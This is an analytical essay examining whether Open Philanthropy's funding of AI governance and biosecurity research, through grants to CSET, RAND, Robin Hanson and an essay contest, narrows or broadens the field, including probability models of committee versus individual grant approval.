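Matheny did leave, and Open Philanthropy continued its support. Dewey Murdick had taken over as director by August 2021, when Open Philanthropy made its largest later grant, $38.9 million over three years. It had given $8 million the previous January, and it recorded both grants as general support. Its total support came to more than $100 million. Although the larger grant was unrestricted, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes it as intended "particularly for its work on security and artificial intelligence".

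CSET's leaders say that its funding leaves the centre free. Announcing the 2021 money, Murdick said that CSET's researchers could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables, and that experts shaped the research agenda. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported similar remarks in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. In the same article, Tessa Baker, the director of operations, said it was fundamental to the larger grant that Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement. Together, the two accounts suggest that the agreement fixed the mission and the researchers chose topics within it.

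An outside observer had the same impression. ChinaTalk's *CSET*, which introduces an interview with Murdick in a newsletter about China and technology, attributes some of the centre's success to "hands-off grant money" of over $10 million a year. Its author guessed that some CSET reports cost more than $750,000, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at a typical policy shop. With that budget, the centre could buy commercial datasets and employ its own data scientists. A researcher with a small project grant may be just as free to choose a method but unable to afford it.

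According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the centre's research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and from its own staff, who look for areas where more data would help. The page lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its top tier, for gifts of $10 million or more. Toner, who became interim executive director in September 2025, was asked that year on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours whether CSET had to worry about pandering to its funders. She said that every organisation has to watch for this, and that CSET worked hard to report what it believed to be true rather than what Open Philanthropy might like to hear. She added that funders often gave this independence as their reason for supporting CSET.

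Everyone at a think tank has an interest in appearing independent, so its research is better evidence than what its staff say. Open Philanthropy made CSET's founding grant partly because it feared the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority. Yet some of CSET's earliest research identified chip-making machinery that the United States and its allies could withhold from China, and Toner cites the resulting strategic advantage as a reason for such controls. In its report on 2025, CSET (2026) describes a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", an analysis of nearly 3,000 Chinese military contracts, and work on biotechnology and the labour market. This range is much wider than one would expect from researchers trying to please a funder worried about AI accidents.

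The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because the funder's views may have changed. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen thought it very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. Open Philanthropy is also missing from CSET's list of donors for 2025. The centre gives no reason, and the list may leave out money from earlier multi-year grants. But if the funding had ended, the 2025 research would be little evidence of how the centre behaved while it depended on Open Philanthropy.

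There is no sign in this record that Open Philanthropy interfered with the centre's findings. Open Philanthropy's influence came mostly before the research started, when it decided that Washington needed a security think tank concerned with AI and agreed to pay for one under Matheny.

### What Good Ventures would not fund

Open Philanthropy's staff, however flexible, had to work within limits set by Good Ventures. In 2024 the foundation decided to stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which had received less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default to stop expanding into new causes. For example, it would not fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, although the staff had wanted to explore the subject. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees who lost support and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

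Good Ventures also declined some right-of-centre work on AI policy. In his November 2024 post, Muehlhauser wrote that policy work aimed at conservative audiences was especially urgent, and that his colleagues regularly recommended it to "several funders". When a reader noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures among them, Muehlhauser confirmed that the foundation did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but that Good Ventures was far from avoiding everything even slightly right of centre. He added that it funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, including a fellowship programme that places experts in government.

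In October 2025 Good Ventures relaxed both restrictions. It became willing to support work on digital minds and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre policy grants case by case.

These restrictions don't strictly contradict the claim to be hands-off, because they concern the choice of field and grantees. But a group's politics are closely connected with the policies it is likely to recommend, so a donor that turns down a conservative group because of what it advocates comes close to choosing conclusions, even if it never asks a grantee to change its work.

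The restrictions would matter less if applicants could easily find the money elsewhere. Muehlhauser thought they could. He said that his team had searched for years for good right-of-centre projects and had found only a few, while millions of dollars, and perhaps tens of millions, were waiting for them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, did not believe this. He thought Muehlhauser simply never met most of the people who could do such work. (Open Philanthropy had cut some of Lightcone's own funding.)

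Habryka also argued that Good Ventures supplied 95% or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so other donors could not make up for its refusals. Muehlhauser replied, "This isn't true", and said it was untrue of his own team in particular. Habryka offered to bet that the share for 2024 would be above 90%, excluding grants that other donors would have made anyway, but conceded that the figure for AI governance might be substantially lower.

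When Muehlhauser pointed to a large pooled fund as a counterexample, Habryka worked through the numbers. He estimated that donors other than Good Ventures were putting about $20 million a year into the pool, and he gave Open Philanthropy credit for half of it. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. With one such fund, its share would be:

600 ÷ (600 + 10) = 98%.

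With three of them, it would be:

600 ÷ (600 + 30) = 95%.

Habryka may well have been right about Open Philanthropy as a whole and Muehlhauser right about AI. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy estimated that the other donors it advised would give more than $50 million in 2024 to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. If half of this followed its advice, that $25 million would be only 4% of the $625 million it influenced across all causes. But it would be about 13% of the combined total for AI, since the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). By 2025, other donors were supplying about a fifth of everything Coefficient Giving directed, according to its own count, which includes any gifts they would have made anyway.

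Even by the lower estimates, Good Ventures supplied most of the money. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the other donors did not act on most of its recommendations. A group that Good Ventures ruled out in 2024 could therefore impress the programme staff and still get no funding.

### Designing projects in 2026

In 2026, Coefficient Giving became more involved in deciding which projects should exist. In May, while recruiting grantmakers, it described three sources of its AI grants. Some began as outside proposals, often with "some creative steering and reshaping" by the investigator. Others renewed support for existing grantees, with a focus on expanding the best ones. For the rest, staff identified a gap in the field, looked for a strong founder to fill it and helped that person start a new organisation.

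In active grantmaking, a funder designs a project and recruits someone to lead it. Coefficient Giving said it was doing more of this because it expected transformative AI sooner than it had previously and had not received good applications to fill many important gaps. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. It wanted dozens of new projects, including a scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying agreements about AI, and more specialised outside auditors.

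Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, takes this further. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes a public call for founders of AI safety initiatives, backed by talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals and more direct outreach. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas for new initiatives, each endorsed by a grantmaker who wants to fund a solution. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* also encourages founders to propose ideas that aren't on the list. However, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI.

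The older description still seems right about conclusions. Nothing in these plans suggests that Coefficient Giving wants to decide what its grantees find, and someone who starts a scorecard could presumably still give a company a grade that surprises the funder. Faster decisions may even reduce interference. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute just 12 days after its first conversation with the founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, which left little time to rewrite his plans.

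The description fits the terms of projects much less well. Someone Coefficient Giving recruits to build a scorecard for AI companies has accepted the funder's view of what the field lacks, and usually much of its view of how to address it. In 2024 Muehlhauser could say that most of the money went to talent and basic knowledge, but the projects Coefficient Giving wanted in May 2026 included some that would both build particular safety technologies and advocate for them. Its staff may still spend little time on advocacy, but they are choosing more of the measures that their grantees will promote. Its grantmakers have also encouraged some grantees to propose bigger plans, and Coefficient Giving takes pride in those cases.

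This is partly a return to an old practice, since CSET also began with a gap the funder had identified and a founder it trusted. But CSET's subject was broad enough to include chips, biotechnology and the Chinese army, and the centre had five years of funding before it published anything. Tailwind's smallest awards, of $200,000 to $2 million, last 9 to 18 months, although exceptional founding teams can apply for much more. A founder with a narrower brief and a shorter grant would have less room to turn the project into something the funder had not expected.

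Active grantmaking could also broaden the field by producing work that no applicant had thought to propose, but it disadvantages people whose ideas the staff have not thought of. Tailwind is open to such ideas, but it is looking for people who will start organisations or new teams within existing ones. A law professor who wants a year to study an unfashionable question about AI treaties could have sent a short application to the 2024 call, but would be a poor fit for Tailwind.

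## The defence that it has paid for disagreement

Researchers may agree with a funder about everything important even if it leaves them free to disagree. Defenders therefore add that Open Philanthropy knowingly paid people who thought it was wrong. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that it had funded "hundreds of people" who rejected fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI posed such risks. Berger and Oehlsen called the disagreement among its early grantees "a feature of our approach, not a bug". If they are right, funding people who disagree helps with the problem of blind spots, because they are likely to think of objections that have never occurred to the funder's staff.

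How much this defence helps depends on what the dissenters dispute. Some dispute facts. A biologist might share the funder's worry about AI and terrorism, for instance, but find that current models are not much use to terrorists. Others go further and dispute the programme's premises. An economist who thinks transformative AI is a century away would consider most of the programme premature. Others dispute the legitimacy of the funder's role or of the way it has framed the field. A political theorist might argue that a couple whose fortune came from Facebook should not choose what a field studies, or that a field built around catastrophe neglects the people AI already harms.

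### Robin Hanson's grant

In June 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant to George Mason University for the economist Robin Hanson. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* gives the total as $277,435, including $12,910 added a year later to cover the rising cost of releasing Hanson from teaching. Hanson proposed to assume that human-level AI would come from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no single company or state in control, and to work out how this would affect society. Open Philanthropy hoped the work would lead to a book.

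Many people in AI safety then worried about a "hard takeoff", in which one system improves so fast that nobody has time to respond. Hanson thought this unlikely, and Open Philanthropy's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) records that the funder's staff interviewed him about his reasons two months before the award. They did not think his alternative was necessarily the most likely future, and their main worry was that they might later decide they should have seen it was very unlikely. They recommended the grant anyway because they wanted someone to analyse many different scenarios. They also believed that Hanson would otherwise turn to other research, and were fairly confident that no other funder planned to pay for this work.

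The money does not seem to have softened his views. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview from about when the grant period ended, he told AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy also funded, that AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He reasoned that most innovation consists of many small improvements, so AI would probably arrive gradually and people would notice its problems in time to deal with them. He compared building a field to study those problems in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He also complained that people worried about AI risk engaged too little with their critics.

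In *Automation*, Hanson (2019) described a study with Keller Scholl that tested a related claim. They used 1,505 expert reports on how far 832 types of American job had been automated between 1999 and 2019, and found no sign of an automation revolution. They could not rule out that the experts' standards had drifted, which might have hidden a large increase. A funder preparing for transformative AI would probably not have asked for this conclusion, whether or not the grant paid for the study.

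Hanson's timetable looks much less plausible in 2026 than it did in 2019. That doesn't count against the grant, because a funder can't know in advance which dissent will prove correct. The grant is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to support a critic of its premises, but it was small and may have been a one-off. George Mason appears once in Open Philanthropy's list of 37 grants from 2015 to 2020, while the Wilson Center appears three times and the Future of Humanity Institute five. Hanson may never have asked for more funding.

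### Two studies of AI and biological weapons

Berger and Oehlsen's main example is a pair of papers that Politico discussed in one 2024 article. By their account, one found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, from the research organisation RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy had funded the groups behind both papers.

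They do not name the first paper, but their description fits a 2023 experiment at MIT. Two of its authors worked for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that had received about $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy. Three groups of students without graduate training in science asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave advice about acquiring them. The experiment had no control group of students using only a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots gave the students any information they would not have found anyway.

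The blogger 1a3orn (2023) emphasised this gap in *Propaganda or Science*, after following every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on the dangers of openly releasing powerful models. Apart from statements by AI companies, the evidence rested on this one experiment, and Open Philanthropy had funded several of the organisations that produced or cited it. 1a3orn accused the funder of paying for research that was "always going to give the same result". The accusation is serious for this defence because a study without a control group cannot show that AI makes no difference, however independent its authors are.

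A second SecureBio study had the same flaw. A co-author replied to 1a3orn that the team had considered a search-engine control and decided against it. The co-author agreed that the paper did not show existing open models to be a significant danger, but maintained that more capable ones would be. The co-author also hoped that forthcoming work from RAND and others would be more rigorous.

RAND (2024) did make the comparison. Twelve teams planned a biological attack, with a limit of 80 hours. Some had only the internet and others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage from the language model, and RAND itself wanted future studies to test more models, with more researchers and less unhelpful variability. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin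 of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the teams could choose how to pursue their goal. This made the results easier to generalise, but it also required many experts to evaluate 15 diverse scenarios. RAND had also added a team of experienced language-model users partway through.

The two papers disagree less than Berger and Oehlsen's contrast suggests, although Berger and Oehlsen did acknowledge that the conditions differed. The MIT group asked whether chatbots would give dangerous information to non-experts, while RAND asked whether a chatbot was more useful than the internet alone. A chatbot could easily give non-experts dangerous information without being more useful than the internet.

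RAND's result refutes the claim that Open Philanthropy's grantees always reached the same conclusion, and there are other counterexamples. A commenter reminded 1a3orn that the funder had supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. Another commenter, James Smith, pointed to research funded by Open Philanthropy which concluded that AI was not an important contributor to the risk and that restricting access to it would not be effective.

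It is harder to say that Open Philanthropy paid for RAND's finding, because Berger and Oehlsen claim only that it had funded the group. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists a $6 million gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy made another such gift, of $2.5 million, in 2025, and had earlier backed Matheny to found CSET. Discretionary money leaves plenty of room for results the funder dislikes, but it also lets the funder take credit for research it did not choose.

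The argument continued as the models improved. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review co-written by the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, judged the existing studies to be nascent and often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. RAND later published a paper on the other side, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. It reported that three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions when questioned, and warned that flawed safety assessments might be creating a false sense of security. By August 2026 a RAND team was studying how AI agents could reduce the expertise needed to make biological weapons, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

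RAND has published opposite conclusions about different models, as one would expect from researchers who follow the evidence. But nearly everyone in this dispute, including those who reported sceptical findings, was answering a question that the funder already thought important.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that could change its mind on two subjects: when transformative AI might arrive and how great a risk it would pose. According to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, it received 135 entries and awarded prizes to six.

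| Prize | Winner | What the essay argued |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | There is less than a 1% chance that AI will, by default, only pretend to share its trainers' goals |
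| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past cases can supply a starting estimate of the risk of catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people probably does not threaten human survival |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty at each step makes low-risk futures look more likely |

All six were more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, for example, argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within a few decades, they would save less and borrow more, so long-term real interest rates would rise. Rates were low, so either the markets were badly wrong or transformative AI was not close. If an argument like this succeeds, it removes much of the case for spending heavily on AI risk now.

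Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* gives a total of $225,000, which matches the sum of the six prizes. That total includes nothing for the Forecasting Research Institute, although Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that the contest's top prize went to the institute for a paper that strongly challenged their thinking.

Schukraft's announcement shows that this was a mistake. The institute received $75,000, more than any contest winner, but Schukraft described the award as separate from the contest. The award recognised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which subject experts debated threats to humanity with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Schukraft called the results the best recent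 challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

Correcting the error makes the contest less impressive but gives the defence better evidence. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, but in December 2022, after the tournament had finished, it recommended two grants to the institute worth $6.3 million over three years, or 28 times the contest's prize money. Its largest support for a source of dissent therefore came through ordinary institutional grants. However, the institute studies forecasting and is not committed to scepticism, so it could just as well publish forecasts that alarm people.

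The contest also deserves less credit for prompting dissent than the list of winners suggests. Open Philanthropy described it as the successor to a competition with much larger prizes run by the Future Fund, a defunct foundation with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage people who had already begun essays for that competition to publish them. As a group, the winning essays did not change the judges' views much. The judges were not necessarily closed-minded, since Schukraft wrote that they had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

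### Criticism of AI companies

Muehlhauser also wrote in 2024 that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies in their official communications, and that he thought this happened too rarely. After readers expressed doubt, he posted a "convenience sample" in January 2025 of 32 links that a colleague had collected to criticism by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. Twenty-nine led to posts on the social network X, six of them from one person's account. The other three included a safety report card on AI companies, for which several grantees had served as graders, and an open letter on employees' right to warn the public, which several had signed.

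Habryka questioned the inclusion of one critic, Kelsey Piper, because she wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that had never listed Open Philanthropy as a funder. Muehlhauser's colleague checked the list again, and two days after posting it Muehlhauser confirmed that the entries for Piper and a second Future Perfect writer were mistakes. Habryka had also questioned the entry for a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, but Open Philanthropy had funded that organisation. The correction removes two of the 32 links and does not change the general point, but it shows that even the funder's own staff could easily count the wrong people as grantees.

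The sample is a reasonable answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy's money buys silence about AI companies, but it is weak evidence of dissent. Muehlhauser, the programme director, considered the companies' safety precautions inadequate and wanted to hear more criticism of them, so a grantee who attacks OpenAI's safety record is agreeing with him. Most of the links also led to individuals' own posts, which are little evidence of what their organisations say officially.

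### The hundreds of dissenters

Muehlhauser's more important claim was that hundreds of people funded by Open Philanthropy rejected its premises, but he linked to one example and named no one in the text. An informative test would be whether the funder has supported Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, who are among the best-known sceptics of catastrophic AI risk. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. Muehlhauser, Berger and Oehlsen do not mention them as grantees, and Princeton does not appear in the list of 37 grants up to 2020. It is unclear whether either has received money from the funder since then.

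Any such grant from Open Philanthropy would support this defence if it paid the two sceptics to develop the argument that AI is a normal technology. If it paid them to measure how well AI agents complete tasks, it would not necessarily be funding their scepticism.

The same distinction applies to Muehlhauser's figure of hundreds. The figure is easy to believe, because few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI, and some of the many professors and security analysts it funded presumably thought the catastrophic scenarios far-fetched. But an analyst who privately dismisses the danger and writes about the supply of computer chips adds nothing to the published case against the funder's premises. The charge of narrowing is about what the field studies and concludes, and its members' private opinions are only indirect evidence of that.

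### Which kinds of dissent are missing

| What the dissent concerns | Clearest examples | Support from the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | RAND's 2024 finding and the other sceptical work on biological risk | Large gifts to institutions, with no clear amount for each study |
| Premises | Hanson | $277,435 over three years |
| Premises | The six contest essays | $225,000, paid once |
| Premises | The Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million over three years, and a $75,000 award |
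| Legitimacy or framing | None of the defenders' examples | None |

Dissent over facts is common, as in any healthy research programme. Some funded work disputes premises, but one institute received most of the money for it.

The disagreement it paid for also comes mostly from one side. The contest rewarded people who thought Open Philanthropy was too worried about AI, and no essay arguing that it was not worried enough won a prize. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the latter view. It argues that the funder had bad timelines and estimates of the chance of ruin, and that these controlled funding at the expense of "saner beliefs". Open Philanthropy did make several grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known organisation with this more pessimistic view, though mostly for technical research.

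This looks like a significant gap in hindsight. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, which felt bold at the time. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen thought that some of their early views on the pace of AI now seemed accurate or even conservative. So if the funder's forecasts were wrong, they were probably too slow, and the contest paid for essays pushing them the other way. (The judges could only choose among the essays people sent.)

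None of the defenders' examples concerns the funder's legitimacy or the framing of the field. Such arguments didn't fit the contest's rules. An essay claiming that AI governance should prioritise studying police surveillance over extinction would not have changed anyone's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Hanson came closest when he told AI Impacts that AI risk took up far too much of the attention people give to the future, but his grant was for analysing a scenario. One of the grants to 2020 went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that may well have doubted the funder's priorities, but the list of grants alone doesn't show that it used the money to say so.

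This absence may be because such critics did not apply, staff turned them down, or grantees with these opinions were afraid to criticise the funder. The examples do not show which explanation is correct.

### What a list of examples can prove

To know whether funded researchers hold a wide range of views, we need to know how many people were funded as well as how many of them dissent. Suppose Muehlhauser's "hundreds" means 300. Dissenters are then half of those funded if Open Philanthropy's money has reached 600 people, but only 5% if it has reached 6,000. Both totals are possible, partly because it isn't obvious who counts as funded. The total might include only the leaders of funded projects, or also every employee of a funded institute and everyone who has held a scholarship.

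Even the right percentage would need to be compared with the share of all qualified researchers who reject the funder's premises. If that share were 40%, a representative group of 6,000 would contain 2,400 dissenters, and having only 300 would be a sign of severe narrowing. If it were 5%, 300 would be the expected number from a funder that paid no attention to opinions.

The list of grants from 2015 to 2020 includes 22 that Open Philanthropy guessed were almost entirely for AI governance. Hanson's is the only one of these that plainly went to a known critic of the funder's premises. That is about 5% of the grants by number but a much smaller share of the money, since the founding grant to CSET alone was almost 200 times as large. The 5% is a minimum, because it is hard to tell from the other recipients' names what they believed or wrote. A proper count would require reading the work that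 came out of each grant.

Critics also rely on selected examples. 1a3orn examined the citations on one subject in one policy paper. This is enough to show that a weak experiment had become too influential, but not that Open Philanthropy's grantees generally say what it wants to hear. Anyone can list grantees who agree with the funder, just as Muehlhauser's colleague listed outspoken ones.

### Prizes and institutions

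A simple count would also treat a prize and an institute as one example each, although they have very different effects on a field. The contest paid for essays after people had written them, and 129 of the 135 entries won nothing. Spread over all the entries, the prize money comes to:

$225,000 ÷ 135 = $1,667 per entry.

A contest suits people who have already written something, or who can spend weeks on an entry that may not win. The winners could use the money as they liked, but nothing in the contest paid them to answer objections, collect more data or hire anyone. CSET had five years of funding from the start, so it could train analysts and still be there when a government official called two years later.

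If a funder gives institutes to people who share its premises but only prizes to sceptics, the believers will train most of the next generation. The sceptics will have been heard, but students they persuade will have nowhere to work. The support for the Forecasting Research Institute is important because it breaks this pattern. It gave an organisation three years to keep testing the funder's beliefs, even though that was not its only purpose. Hanson's grant falls in between because it lasted long enough for a serious project but supported only one professor and an assistant.

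### How defenders can answer

Defenders can say that dissenters do not need to be represented in proportion to their numbers, because one good argument can change the minds of thousands of people. If Halperin, Mazlish and Chow had been right about interest rates, it would not have mattered that they were three people with a $50,000 prize. This reply works well for objections that fit in an essay. It works less well for objections that need years of evidence, such as the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe have distorted regulation, because gathering that evidence requires salaries and data.

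They can also point out that people who think AI catastrophe is very unlikely will usually prefer to work on something else, so sceptics would be scarce among the grantees of even a perfectly open-minded funder. This self-selection is probably a large part of the explanation. A low share of dissenters therefore would not prove bias, but a funder that wants serious criticism has to recruit it, as Open Philanthropy did with the contest.

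As for legitimacy, few funders pay people to argue that funders should have less power, and a critic who took the money would have trouble being believed. Other foundations are better placed to fund that work, and Humanity AI's grants to the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute suggest that some will at least support research with a different framing. This excuses the funder, but it also means that a field cannot get every kind of criticism from its main source of money.

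Even the dissent that such a funder pays for is limited, because its staff choose the dissenters. They had already interviewed Hanson about his doubts when they recommended his grant, and they set the contest's questions and judged the answers. Paying for criticism in this way is a good way to test beliefs the staff already know to be controversial, but it is less likely to uncover a mistake that none of them suspects. The missing control group in the MIT experiment was an ordinary mistake, and nobody was paying 1a3orn, who publicised it, to look for it.

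## The defence that hits-based giving makes room for unorthodox work

A funder that lets individual programme officers back projects on their own can pay for work that most of its staff doubt. Open Philanthropy has favoured something like this since 2016, when Karnofsky published his essay on hits-based giving, and its defenders offer the policy as an answer to the claim about selection. An unorthodox agenda, meaning a research programme that most evaluators in the field would rate poorly or think misguided, may then need only one supporter, rather than the many it would need at a funder that decides by consensus.

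### From expected value to individual judgement

Karnofsky's argument starts from expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, he compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented.

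He considered the two equally promising. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as a success would be large enough.

The argument so far only makes long shots acceptable. Karnofsky used historical examples to argue that they are often better. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, a podcast interview with Karnofsky, the scientists behind the contraceptive pill could not proceed without a $40,000 cheque from the activist Katharine McCormick. One success on that scale would make up for many failures. Karnofsky conceded in the interview that such cases were cherry-picked, and a collection of successes can't show how many similar bets failed.

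He also argued that foundations can take risks that governments and companies avoid, because they do not answer to voters or shareholders. He added that ideas with strong evidence and wide support have usually been funded already, so a funder looking for neglected work will tend to fund ideas that lack both.

Karnofsky concluded that if the best opportunities look odd to most informed people, a funder that insists on strong evidence or expert agreement will miss them. He still wanted to know what experts thought, and would have taken it as a bad sign if none of them agreed with him, but he was willing to side with a few when experts disagreed with one another. He expected compromise among many people to produce defensible grants but seldom extraordinary ones, because the case for an extraordinary grant often depends on knowledge that its advocate cannot fully explain to others. He therefore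 wanted as few decision-makers as possible. In the long run, the best-informed staff member on each cause would largely determine its strategy and grants.

That last step matters most for the charge of narrowing, but it doesn't follow from expected value. A committee could understand the arithmetic and vote for long shots, so defenders need a reason to think committees usually won't.

### How voting filters out unusual proposals

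Economists had already modelled the problem. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studied how an organisation's structure combines the mistakes of its decision-makers, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they called a "polyarchy", any one of several decision-makers can approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees, where every member evaluates the project and it goes ahead if enough of them approve.

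If each of n members independently approves a project with probability p, the probability that at least k of them approve is

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

To apply this to grants, assume that an evaluator approves an ordinary proposal with probability 0.6 and an unorthodox one with probability 0.2. The chance that at least three of five evaluators approve the unorthodox proposal is

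10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or about 6%.

The chance that at least one of five approves it is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67%.

| Who has to approve | Ordinary proposal | Unorthodox proposal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five evaluators | 8% | 0.03% | 243 to 1 |
| A majority of five | 68% | 6% | 12 to 1 |
| A single evaluator | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| Any one of five independent funders | 99% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |

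In this example, an individual evaluator is three times as likely to approve the ordinary proposal as the unorthodox one. Majority voting raises that ratio to twelve, even though no committee member is more conventional than the individual. Karnofsky's distrust of consensus is therefore well founded, at least when evaluators judge separately and then vote.

But the same calculation favours having several funders. Replacing the committee with one programme officer more than triples the unorthodox proposal's chance, from 6% to 20%, and replacing that officer with five independent funders more than triples it again. Anyone who favours individual discretion because it helps unusual work therefore has about as much reason to want more than one large funder. Karnofsky came close to this conclusion when he wrote that he would be more optimistic about a world where individuals pursued ideas that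 excited them, and the better ideas gained support as they succeeded, than about one where everybody agreed beforehand on what to pursue.

Five programme officers inside one organisation could have the same effect if each could fund the same kinds of work without the others' consent. Open Philanthropy instead aimed to have one person largely set the direction for each cause. An applicant who failed to convince that person could not simply try a colleague with different tastes.

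Having several funders also has drawbacks. An unorthodox applicant who approached the five funders one at a time, stopping at the first success, would write an average of 3.4 applications, and the funders would have to read them. Evaluation costs are central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis, because an organisation that could evaluate projects for free could keep adding evaluators until it made almost no mistakes. Five funders would also approve more bad projects, including harmful ones, which is the basis of the "unilateralist's curse".

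The model also leaves out discussion. Its committee members only vote yes or no, whereas a real member who understands an odd proposal can explain it to the others and perhaps win them over. The others can also talk that member out of supporting it. The approval rates above are invented, and only studies of actual reviewers can show whether the gap between committees and individuals is close to this large.

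### Shared taste and layers of approval

The 67% depends on the five funders judging independently. If they all share one taste, an applicant whom one of them rejects will hear the same from the other four, and the chance falls back to 20%. If they share a single judgement on half of all proposals and judge independently on the rest, it is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.44, or 44%.

Open Philanthropy deliberately looked for staff whose judgement resembled Karnofsky's and Tuna's. Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that the ideal was to find people who would decide as he and Tuna would if they had more expertise, context and time, and he encouraged programme officers to look for grantees in the same spirit. A donor who plans to defer to others has good reason to want this. But each round of hiring and grantmaking on this principle makes later judgements more like earlier ones.

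He knew that the obvious alternative, backing the most impressive people a funder could find, was also biased, because it would favour people who were already successful and worked in fields that were already popular. He also didn't require staff to share Open Philanthropy's outlook fully, because too few people did. The policy probably protected the organisation quite well against conventional opinion in the wider world, but much less well against the conventional opinion within the organisation.

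Discretion also depends on what happens above the programme officer. In 2018 Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that Open Philanthropy tried to minimise the number of people who could veto a grant, but he and Tuna still reviewed each one. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this is a hierarchy, the structure that is hardest on unusual proposals. If a programme officer and one senior colleague each independently approved 20% of unorthodox proposals, both would approve only

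0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

That is worse than the majority vote. With two independent reviewers above the officer, the figure drops below 1%.

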